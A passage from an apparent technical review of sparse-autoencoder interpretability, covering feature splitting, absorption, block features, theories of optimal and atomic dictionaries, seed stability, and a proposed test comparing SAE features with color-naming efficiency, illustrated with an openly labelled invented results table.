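The encoder may explain this. It turns a feature on when the activation extends far enough in the feature's direction. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.99 limits a feature to points within about 8 degrees of its direction. At a radius of 2, the same threshold includes points up to about 60 degrees away. Narrow slices are therefore hard to maintain when activation strength varies, as it probably does in real models.

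Dalili and Mahdavi got a similar number in artificial data with concepts of 1 to 16 dimensions. With an L0 of 64, a TopK SAE used about two features per dimension at every concept size, such as 8 features for 4 dimensions and 32 for 16. When they lowered L0 to 32, the SAE used 647 features for the 16-dimensional concepts and captured only 47 percent of their variance, down from 93 percent. Extensive tiling may therefore be mainly a problem when L0 is too low for the concepts. If so, researchers could avoid much of it by allowing more active features, without changing the width.

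Evidence from real dictionaries is inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues found that the frequency with which features fire falls roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ in one Gemma dictionary and $i^{-0.74}$ in another. They suggest from this that $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1 + a$, so these figures would imply a negative $a$, which would be evidence against crowding. Tiling, composition and absorption may also make feature frequencies differ from concept frequencies.

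They also checked for features with nearly identical directions, which extensive tiling should produce, and found few in the Gemma dictionaries. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had more, but some may simply be duplicates.

However, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 features in a published Mistral-7B dictionary that respond to the names of months. The 12 most important account for only 28 percent of the 77 features' activity on those names. This suggests that the dictionary spreads a single ring across many features, although some of the 77 may represent other things about the text.

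### Features with several dimensions

Features with several directions, like the blocks of Fel and colleagues, can also represent such shapes. A block's overall strength indicates whether a concept is present, and the balance between its directions indicates which version. A two-dimensional block could represent a whole ring of months.

Blocks can shorten the description of an activation because the sender only has to identify which blocks are active. Suppose a dictionary has 24,576 directions and 24 of them are active. Identifying which 24 are active takes about 271 bits. If the directions come in blocks of three, there are 8,192 blocks, 8 of which are active, and identifying those takes about 89 bits. The strengths take the same number of bits in both cases.

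The disadvantage of blocks is that each one always uses all of its directions, even when fewer would do. An ordinary SAE can use any combination of directions, so it may reach the same error with fewer active. Fel and colleagues therefore compared total description lengths. For the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and these were shorter than those from single directions at every width and sparsity they tried. Larger blocks left less error to correct, but recording the additional strengths took more bits than this saved.

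A separate measurement gave a similar answer. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 directions, the average block effectively used only about three.

They also tested blocks on artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Individual blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each shape, while the matching units of an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 percent. The test favors blocks because the data have exactly the structure that blocks are designed for.

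A more realistic example comes from InceptionV1, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves, each at a limited range of orientations. SAE features cover most of the orientations between those ranges, but each feature also responds to only a limited range. Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to curves at every orientation and represents the orientation by position within the block. A family of features in one dictionary can therefore correspond to a single feature in another.

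For language models, Dalili and Mahdavi compared blocks of six directions with ordinary SAEs that had the same total number of directions. They tested them on GPT-2 Small with ten families of words, including months, numbers and colors:

| | Blocks | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average absorption for word families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the exact word from up to six directions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
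| Model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The absorption result is partly due to counting a whole block as one unit. Blocks also did better on the first-letter test at the same L0, with each direction counted separately. But they preserved slightly less of the model's performance, and their activity was harder to predict from a short description. A label such as "months" leaves out the position within the block, which may be the most useful part.

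With blocks, we still have to choose a level of detail. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with a different region for each. It could count as one feature for expressions of time or as four features that share a block. In the DINOv3 results, the best block size also became somewhat smaller as the dictionary grew, so the choices of block size and width affect each other. Blocks of two to four dimensions worked best there, but DINOv3 deals only with images, so we don't know whether the same sizes would be best for language models.

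### Color words and slices of a ring

Color words also divide a continuous range into slices, but there the reason is that finer words tell the listener more. An SAE can represent any hue on a ring exactly by activating two neighboring features at the right strengths, like a speaker who says "bluish green". Once it has four directions, dividing the ring more finely lowers the sparsity penalty but doesn't make the hue more precise, unless the SAE can activate only one feature per hue.

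The usual SAE loss also lacks the complexity penalty in the Information Bottleneck (IB), so another slice can be worth adding even when its benefit is tiny.

The boundaries between slices may also be less meaningful than those between colors. On a perfectly even ring, we could rotate all the features by the same angle and the dictionary would work just as well. Human color space is uneven, and nearly all real vocabularies became less efficient when Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted them along the hue dimension. Researchers could try the same test on features that tile a ring. If the rotated slices work equally well, we learn little about the model from where the original boundaries fall.

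Some rings have natural divisions. The days of the week occupy only seven places, so if a dictionary already has one feature for each day, dividing the ring further would help little. A ring of hues could also have natural divisions if the model groups colors into clusters, or it could have none if the model represents them evenly.

Blocks might make it easier to apply the IB to such cases, because an active block has only one position at a time, much as a speaker has one color in mind. Researchers could measure how often each position occurs and how similarly the model behaves at nearby positions, then look for the most informative set of labels at each level of complexity, though they would still have to decide how many labels to use.

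## Whether any set of features is privileged

Splitting, composition and absorption might reflect how a language model organizes its concepts, or they might be side effects of how researchers train SAEs. Two theories support different answers. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the properties of an optimal dictionary and traces much of the odd behavior of SAEs to the training loss. If this theory is right, the level of detail in a dictionary comes mostly from the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atomic features, and proves that SAEs should find the most common of these first. Under that assumption, the features exist independently of any dictionary, and a wider dictionary finds more of them.

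### Why nested features are unstable

Dorrell analyzes the usual loss, with the sum of the strengths as its penalty, and assumes that every strength takes its best possible value, which a real encoder only approximates. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss, and this gives a condition that every pair of features must meet. Let θ be the angle between their directions, z₂ the strength of feature 2 on one input, and z̄₂ its average strength over all inputs. Then

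$$\min\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2}-1\right)\ \le\ -\cos\theta\ \le\ \max\left(\frac{z_2}{\bar z_2}-1\right)$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which feature 1 is off.

Suppose a "dog" feature is on in 20 percent of inputs and a "Labrador" feature in 5 percent, always together with "dog", and both have a strength of 1 when they are on. "Labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the expression in brackets is always 0/0.05 − 1 = −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both. If their directions differ, the dictionary can lower the penalty through partial absorption.

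Suppose the dictionary has a feature for "other dogs" instead of "dog", which is on in 15 percent of inputs and always off for Labradors. While "Labrador" is off, the expression for "other dogs" ranges from −1 to 1/0.15 − 1 = 5.67, which allows any angle. Splitting has turned an unstable pair into a stable one. Dorrell regards absorption as an example of such splitting, because a "dog" feature that is off for Labradors is in effect an "other dogs" feature.

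A dictionary optimal for this loss can't contain both a feature for base64 and one for digits in base64, even if the model represents both. So when a base64 feature splits, we can't conclude that the model lacks a general concept of base64.

Dorrell found no violations of the condition among 14 million pairs of features in a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using web text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one feature responds to French loan words, which are rare in English. On French text, it is active so often that it is always active when a feature for "as" or "like" is.

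The condition is easy to meet, though. A single text about the Canadian region of Labrador would be enough to meet it for the "Labrador" feature, because the "dog" feature would be off there. But Chanin and colleagues still found partial absorption when the nesting was imperfect.

The loss also affects what happens to information that has no feature of its own. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" feature but no room for "Labrador", it must mix some of the Labrador information into "dog" rather than leave it all in the error, even if the two directions are at right angles in the model.

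Even the number of features for a single quantity can depend on the loss. When λ is small, a quantity gets one feature if it is at its minimum more than half the time. If not, it gets two features that point in opposite directions, one for high values and one for low. Dorrell notes that other researchers had found such pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2, and that the pairs disappear when an SAE allows negative strengths.

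### One feature for each ray

Dorrell shows that, with no limit on width, the loss is as low as possible when each ray of data has its own feature. A ray is a straight line that starts at the decoder's constant offset and runs in one direction. Activations on the same ray can share a feature because they differ only in strength. In a small test, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, and the dictionary used only four features, one for each arm.

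Suppose most inputs contain neither of two concepts, which puts the offset at the point where both are absent. If each concept is either absent or at full strength, the remaining inputs lie on three rays from that point, one for each concept alone and one for both together. With 20 such concepts in every combination, there are more than a million rays. If the strengths vary continuously, even two concepts produce a separate ray for every ratio between them, and features can keep splitting until nearly every activation has its own feature.

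Splitting features stops lowering the loss once every activation's error is at most the penalty coefficient λ. The earlier example had an activation at (3, 4). If λ = 0.1, the offset is zero and there is one feature along each axis, the penalty reduces the best strengths to 2.9 and 3.9. The error is then 0.1 along each axis, or about 0.14 overall, which is more than λ, so another feature would lower the loss. If a single feature points straight at the activation, its best strength is 4.9 and the error is exactly 0.1, so no further feature would lower the loss.

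So for each dataset and each λ, there is a smallest dictionary that no wider one can beat. But its width is the number of rays, and two concepts can produce three rays or thousands.

### When a dictionary is unique

Peng and colleagues don't try to describe the best dictionary for arbitrary data. They make three assumptions about the model:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most K atomic features from a total of M, each with a strength of zero or more.
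- The directions of the features differ enough that different combinations produce clearly different activations.
- The inputs include every combination of K features, with enough variety in their strengths.

They then prove that any dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly must use at least K features at once on some input. An exact dictionary with M features that never uses more than K at once must be the atomic one. An exact dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K at once. If a model had 10,000 atomic features and used at most 50 at a time, an exact dictionary of 9,999 features would need at least 100 active features on some input. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that are larger than the atomic one and no sparser.

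The "blue square" example does not contradict this, because it breaks the third assumption. No object in it is both blue and red, and every color and shape appears at full strength, so nine combined features can reconstruct every object with one active feature instead of two. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, one "blue square" direction would fit only the objects with a particular ratio between the two strengths.

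Real text probably violates the assumption too, since many combinations of concepts never occur. Peng and colleagues concede that one might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumptions. They respond by deriving testable predictions.

### The most common features first

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary should still contain the most common atomic features if it allows the right number of active features and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The features must also appear without one another often enough, because no method could separate two features that always occur together.

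The proof compares combinations of features. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs all activations built from "dog", "French" and "legal", three of its features must span nearly the same space as those three directions. If the same is true for "dog", "angry" and "medical", the dictionary must have a feature close to the "dog" direction, because that is the only direction the two spaces share.

This argument needs the dictionary to reconstruct the relevant combinations well, which limits how many features the theorem covers. If pᵢ is how often the i-th most common feature occurs, a dictionary of width m is guaranteed to find it when

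$$p_i \ \ge\ C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of all features less common than the m-th, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the width. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the rank, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the guarantee covers only about the √(m/C) most common features. Even if C were 1, it would cover only about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in one of 131,072.

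If feature frequency falls more slowly than 1/rank, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Michaud and colleagues found a decline this slow in two Gemma dictionaries, although learned features may differ in frequency from atomic ones. In simulations with known atomic features, SAEs found many more than the theorem guarantees, so Peng and colleagues think a stronger version of the theorem may be true.

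### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one match.

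Here are the results for three of the Gemini dictionaries. The last column shows what happened when they retrained the smaller dictionary with 128 active features:

| Width | Active features | Matched with another random seed | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in every larger one, with 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
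| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

For Nemotron, 69.4 percent of the features at width 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. If wider dictionaries only split features, we would expect far fewer matches. The number of lasting Gemini features also rose 52-fold, from 303 at width 512 to 15,881 at width 32,768, while width rose 64-fold. A square-root law would give an eightfold rise. The theorem as it stands therefore doesn't explain most of the agreement.

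Another result fits the theory well. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen lasting feature was more common than a randomly chosen other feature 80 to 92 percent of the time.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because "blue square" would count as a match for "blue". Peng and colleagues therefore also compared when features are active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. "Blue square" would fail this test if only a third of blue things were square. At width 4,096, 59.7 percent of Gemini features and 66.4 percent of Nemotron features still had a match in every larger dictionary.

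They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, such as one with and one without datasets built from Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 percent of the features matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, at most 15 percent of the directions matched, and usually almost none did. This is a weak baseline, because principal components are known to depend heavily on the data. But SAEs with different seeds don't fully agree even on the same data, so 59 percent may be close to the highest score these dictionaries could get.

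All these results come from embedding models, which represent a whole text at once. Most SAEs for language models instead describe activations at individual tokens, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing such SAEs next.

### Broad features that disappear and return

The theory also predicts that a large enough dictionary contains both broad and narrow features. A broad feature lost to splitting should therefore come back as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found such a case among Gemini features for words that start with "a". The table shows how often the main "a" feature was active on words with four different beginnings:

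| Width | Active features | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the dip with an example about pets. If a dictionary has room for only one feature, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it is active on both animals. With room for two, the best features are "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no feature covers all pets. With room for three, "pet", "cat" and "dog" can each have a feature.

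But the larger dictionaries in the experiment also had more active features (a higher L0). When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries 128 active features too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features, in which case L0 would matter more than width.

If the theory is right, the atomic features include many levels of detail at once, and none of these levels has the special status that the basic level has in human naming. Looking for one correct level would then be a mistake. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries keep about as many broad features as small ones and add a long tail of narrow ones. By contrast, k-means clusters keep getting smaller as their number increases. The Gemini dictionary with 131,072 features has one feature for food, another for potatoes and a third for hash browns.

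### Total strength or number of active features

The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different training objectives. As with "blue square", a penalty on total strength favors a combined "pet and cat" feature over separate ones, even when there is room for both. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it can activate both features freely as long as they fit within its limit of 128 active features. Separate features then work better when the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary independently.

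This suggests that researchers could avoid much splitting by allowing more active features and not penalizing their strength, but the evidence is mixed. In Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter tests, allowing more active features (a higher L0) reduced absorption in TopK SAEs but increased it in BatchTopK SAEs. Neither type penalizes total strength.

Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow features in their largest Gemini dictionary. They counted a pair if the broad feature was active in roughly 70 percent or more of the cases where the narrow one was. Dorrell's condition excludes only pairs in which the broad feature is active every time the narrow one is, so pairs with exceptions could exist even in a dictionary that is optimal for Dorrell's loss.

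Nesting also weakens the claim that the features are unique. Suppose "dog" has a strength of 2 and "Labrador" a strength of 1. The same activation results if "dog" has a strength of 2.5 and we subtract half of the "dog" direction from the "Labrador" direction:

$$2\,\text{dog} + 1\,\text{Labrador} \;=\; 2.5\,\text{dog} + 1\,(\text{Labrador} - 0.5\,\text{dog})$$

Both versions are active on the same inputs, so the data favor neither. For nested features, Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a dictionary recovers which inputs activate each feature, not that it recovers the feature's direction.

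Absorption would shift strength the other way, from "dog" to "Labrador". Their assumptions prevent this by letting the narrow feature sometimes be stronger than the broad one, so that the shift would require the broad feature's strength to fall below zero. If real narrow features are usually weaker than their broad ones, this no longer prevents absorption.

### Random seeds and the wrong L0

If a model has one true set of features, SAEs trained from different random seeds should find much the same set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. For one part of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each had only 30 percent of them in common. The disagreement was similar across three language models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with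 a penalty on total feature strength, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

Agreement is much higher between smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found counterparts for about 94 percent of features when they compared small GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, and agreement also declines as width increases in the Gemini dictionaries. We would expect this if common features are easy to find and rare ones are not, so disagreement between wide dictionaries doesn't refute the atomic theory. But we can't tell from the theory whether the features that differ are badly recovered atomic features or don't correspond to anything in the model.

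In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an SAE trained independently with a different seed. The stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones contribute little individually and tend to respond to rare details of wording or spelling.

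Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features cluster in regions with relatively few dimensions, and that these regions reappear with a new seed. Different SAEs seem to describe the same region with different sets of directions. An evenly filled ring would behave this way, because we could rotate its features freely. In such cases the region may be a real part of the model's representation, while the individual features, and perhaps their number, are arbitrary.

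A wrong L0, the number of active features, can cause a different kind of error that comparing seeds may not reveal. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who argue that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. With too few active features, an SAE mixes atomic directions together, and the mixtures resemble each other because they share components. Among the Gemini features for words that start with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions was 0.144 at width 32,768 with 64 active features, and 0.008 at width 131,072 with 128. Peng and colleagues suspect the same problem in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where features for places in San Francisco have similar directions.

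The theorem requires the number of active features to be exactly right, although the simulations tolerated some error. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and it probably varies from text to text. A contract presumably involves more concepts than the single word "potato", but a TopK SAE allows both the same number of features.

### Words that nearly every language has

Peng and colleagues compare their theorem to building a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day could invent a word for the pair, which would save effort most of the time. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would then need another word to remove the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful, so they should appear even in a fairly small vocabulary.

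They suggest that this may help explain why so many languages have words for the same things. Their evidence is the Swadesh list, a set of concepts that have words in practically all languages, such as "I", "knee", "river", "red", "green" and "five". The linguist Morris Swadesh compiled such lists to compare languages, so he looked for meanings he expected to find everywhere. We therefore can't use the list to estimate how much overlap there would be in a random sample of vocabulary.

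Some of the examples aren't universal either. Kayardild and Pirahã have no word for exactly five, and in Culina, green is not the most common name for any color chip.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem predicts additions, whereas a new color word, such as one for green, narrows the meanings of the words that used to cover that color. This narrowing is closer to feature splitting than to the growing list of atomic features that Peng and colleagues describe. Their analogy works better for taxonomies, where "bird" keeps its meaning after speakers learn "sparrow".

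A simpler explanation for shared words is that people everywhere have knees and see the sky. Similarly, AI models may share features because they learn from similar text. Peng and colleagues found that about 11,000 features, or roughly 8 percent, match between their largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries at a correlation threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, about 27,000 match, or 21 percent. The matches include features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, and may reflect the subjects people write about more than a universal set of concepts.

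### Neurons as units

A model's own neurons avoid the problem of width. Unlike SAE features, they also have a claim to be real units, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. The model's computation therefore treats neurons separately, regardless of who is studying it.

Recent work has weakened the usual objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That finding still allows a neuron to represent one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

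Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Explaining a model's behavior therefore doesn't require far more neurons than SAE features, which would have been another reason not to use neurons. They used neurons directly to trace which parts of a model cause a particular output.

Treating neurons as the units still leaves some choices open. Counting positive and negative activations separately can double the number of units, and a designer who gives the next model twice as many neurons may get neurons that respond to narrower sets of inputs. Many SAEs describe the running total that a transformer passes between layers, which every layer adds to. No function acts on the entries of that total one by one, as it does on neurons, so neurons don't provide an obvious set of units there.

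### Whether features are parts of meanings

Philosophers have a related dispute about word meanings. Some think the meaning of "king" consists of simpler meanings such as "male" and "royal", while holists think a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether SAE features support the idea of basic meanings, since an SAE's dictionary appears to build each activation from simpler parts.

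Grindrod argues that being able to rebuild something from a set of parts doesn't make them parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, we could reuse many of the strips to make other words, but the strips wouldn't be components of meaning. Similarly, a dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly without its features being components of meaning.

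The features also don't look like basic meanings. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using the dictionary of 4,096 features from Bricken and colleagues. Four features contribute noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs about the body. Most of the contribution comes from the "grow" feature, so the analysis hardly breaks down the word's meaning. A random sample of features from a Gemma 2 dictionary includes ones for air conditioning systems, pilot credentials and the "namespace" keyword in computer code.

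These examples are few and rely partly on automatically generated labels, which can be wrong. But Bolik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from tests with phrases such as "yellow shovel", where adding an adjective switched off many of the noun's features. They also point out that a TopK SAE already at its limit of active features can't activate one for "yellow" without dropping another, whatever the words mean.

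Grindrod proposes to treat features as further items in a network of similar meanings, on a par with words. That requires a countable set of features, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. But we would expect one between some other concepts, such as blue and green, where the halfway direction could represent turquoise.

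The objection doesn't refute Peng and colleagues, because an atomic feature in their sense doesn't have to be a simple meaning. "Hash browns" could be one, even though a person would explain hash browns in terms of potatoes. But an old philosophical problem applies to both features and meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what remains of the meaning of "red" without the part that means "colored", and thought the remainder was not a possible meaning. "Labrador" without "dog" raises the same question. In the atomic theory, the data don't determine how much of the "dog" direction belongs in the "Labrador" feature, so the remainder has no fixed direction. The theory does still predict when the feature will be active.

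## Testing a dictionary and choosing its size for a job

Researchers could test whether SAE features divide up a subject as efficiently as words do, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest work is probably *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026), which applies sparse coding, an older relative of the SAE, with four to eight elements to the colors of natural scenes rather than to a model's activations. The procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines published methods from research on naming and on SAEs.

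### Prompts and features

Color is the best first domain because the World Color Survey provides the human vocabularies and research on perception provides the similarity space. Kinship has no such space. Le and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to estimate perceptual limits outside domains like color, and without any blur every vocabulary counts as efficient. Numbers have an obvious similarity scale, but features for tens and units would bring back the problem of rules. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* lists personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense among the other systems near the efficient limit. These might suit a text-only model well, since they appear directly in its training data.

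For a language model, the researcher could present the red, green and blue values of each of the 330 color chips in about 25 differently worded prompts, which take the place of the speakers in the survey. All the prompts would end with the same token, and the researcher would apply the SAE to the activation at that token. A vision model could process images of the chips directly.

Next, the researcher finds the features that respond to color. A wide dictionary has so many features that some will seem to follow color by chance, so the researcher should select features on half of the prompts and calculate all scores on the other half.

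Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a strict test of this kind in *HiPACE*, checking whether SAE directions reflect families of words, such as "fruit" and its members, from the lexical database WordNet. They developed their measures on 50 families, fixed every step of the procedure, and then scored new families, 75 at one layer and 41 at another. The correlation their theory predicts weakened only from −0.68 to −0.61 at the first layer and from −0.93 to −0.91 at the second. They also randomly replaced the members of each family with members of other families, and none of the 500 random versions did as well. A measure they had planned earlier mostly reflected how many members a family had. A test on color could have the same problem, so it should compare systems with similar numbers of categories.

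### One feature or several as a word

The color measure requires the probability of each word for each color. The simplest rule is to treat the strongest color feature on each prompt as the word, then calculate the probabilities from the prompts as the color studies did from speakers. All prompts with no active color feature are assigned to one additional word.

Another rule treats each combination of active features as a word, which can change the result a lot. In the earlier row of four colors, suppose feature A is active on colors 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 3 and 4. The combinations are A alone, A with B, B with C, and C alone, so every color has its own word, with 2 bits of complexity and 0.95 bits of accuracy. If A is the strongest feature on colors 1 and 2 and C is the strongest on 3 and 4, counting only the strongest feature gives two words, with 1 bit of complexity and 0.64 bits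 of accuracy. Counting combinations describes what a decoder can use, while counting only the strongest feature describes what a person learns from a single label.

Which rule fits better depends on the SAE. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) matched features to ten classes of images and five star ratings of reviews. Their score, F1, reaches 1 only if a feature is active on every member of a class and nothing else. In SAEs with a sparsity penalty, combinations often did much better than single features. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, requiring five features to be active at once raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. But across both designs they tested, 12 of the 15 classes got their best score from a single feature of a TopK SAE. The most useful number of features per class also rose with L0. Anyone who compares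 dictionaries with different L0 values should therefore report results under both rules, because a change in how features combine could otherwise be mistaken for a change in granularity.

### Similarity and need

Similarity can be measured in people or in the model. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes four standards that researchers have used to judge color representations: geometric color spaces, people's similarity judgments, discrete color categories, and performance on a task. Human similarity is the right choice for testing whether the features would make good words for people. But a dictionary could describe the model perfectly and still score badly, because the model may not represent colors as people do.

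To test how well the features preserve the model's own distinctions, the researcher could swap one color's activation for another's and measure how much the model's answers change. This is better than using distances between activations, which would favor the SAE because its training already minimizes those distances. Zaslavsky and colleagues used a human threshold to set the amount of blur, and the model's equivalent is the distance at which it reliably answers that two colors differ. It is again safer to compare dictionaries by their complexity in bits than by β.

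The researcher could repeat the calculation under three assumptions about need: that all colors are equally common, that need matches what is inferred from human naming, and that it matches frequencies from text. A result that appears under only one of these depends more on that assumption than on the features.

### Baselines and possible results

After making these choices, the researcher calculates complexity and accuracy for each dictionary, ideally at four or more widths, several values of L0 and a few random seeds. The researcher then computes the efficiency curve for the chosen similarity space and need. The scores are of little use without comparisons.

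Clustering is a baseline that shows how much of a result comes from similarity alone. For example, Zaslavsky and colleagues built artificial vocabularies by clustering color chips, and these conveyed warm colors more precisely than cool ones, much as Gibson and colleagues had found for real languages. An SAE's color categories could look human for equally simple reasons. Principal components are another baseline, with the positive and negative sides of each component counted as separate categories.

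Comparing an SAE with a dictionary of random directions shows what the SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports on SAEs trained with some of their parts held at or near random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts with a few features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. But in one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, so it could reach a similarity of up to 0.6 to any concept at right angles to that start, far more than chance. The color test should therefore use fully frozen directions as well.

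The last comparison shifts all the categories along the hue dimension. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* applied this kind of test to color vocabularies passed along chains of human learners. The vocabularies matched real languages clearly worse after the largest shift, which would not have happened if the learners had only made them more regular.

Here are some invented results:

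| Category system (invented data) | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Deviation from the curve | Deviation after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16,000 features | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 2.1 | 1.85 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| SAE with 262,000 features | 4.0 | 3.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| k-means clusters | 2.0 | 1.74 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Random dictionary | 2.0 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

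In this example, increasing the width from 16,000 to 65,000 features hardly changes the color categories, so the new features must represent other subjects. A stable range of widths like this would be the most interesting result, because it would suggest a level of detail that nobody had fixed in advance. At 262,000 features the categories are much finer, and shifting them makes almost no difference, as we would expect if the SAE were tiling the color space with arbitrary boundaries.

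The SAEs do much better than the random dictionary, so their learned directions matter. But they do no better than k-means, so their efficiency may come entirely from grouping similar colors. If the SAEs had clearly beaten k-means, we could conclude they capture something about how colors are used as well as how they look. If they had been far from the curve based on human similarity but close to the curve based on the model's own similarity, the model would be dividing colors efficiently by a standard that people don't share.

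It is also possible that every width would lie close to the curve. Efficiency would then give no reason to prefer any of them.

Human data are a poor guide to very fine categories. The survey's languages have at most 2.65 bits of complexity, so none can be compared with a dictionary at 4 bits. Theories that work for small vocabularies can also fail for larger ones. Other researchers had applied one standard of optimality to vocabularies of up to six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) tested it on larger ones. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the usual number in industrialized societies.

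### How the test could mislead

The prompts might supply the categories. A prompt that mentions grass or asks for one of eleven color names encourages the model to divide colors as English does. Plain numbers also have boundaries. Going from 199 to 200 changes every digit but hardly changes the color, so a feature for numbers that start with 2 could look like a color category. The researcher could write the same colors in another notation, such as the hexadecimal codes used on web pages, and keep only the features that respond to the colors in both notations.

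A feature can also respond to color without affecting what the model does. To check, the researcher can strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the model's answers about color change. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran this kind of test on word families. Adding a family's broad direction to the activations made the model more likely to predict the broad category's name, subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions did much less. But the direction of a single member worked just as well as the broad one. An effect on the output therefore shows that the model uses the general region, but it doesn't show that a particular feature has the right level of detail.

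Weak activity can also make one feature look like a subtype of another. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was always slightly active when a feature for political words such as "Republican" was. If we judged only by when the features fire, we would count the political feature as a kind of time feature. They also found a feature with no clear meaning that was active on about 20 percent of tokens, and many other features seemed to fall under it.

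Absorption could leave gaps in the categories. If a "navy" feature replaces "blue" on dark blue chips, the map of strongest features will show two separate colors, although the model may represent navy as a kind of blue. A linear probe for blue would reveal the missing chips. The replacement feature also may not match a subcategory exactly. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the feature for words with an early "s" missed 682 words that start with S. A feature for the fragment "st" covered 306 of these but also responded to "estanding", which doesn't start with S.

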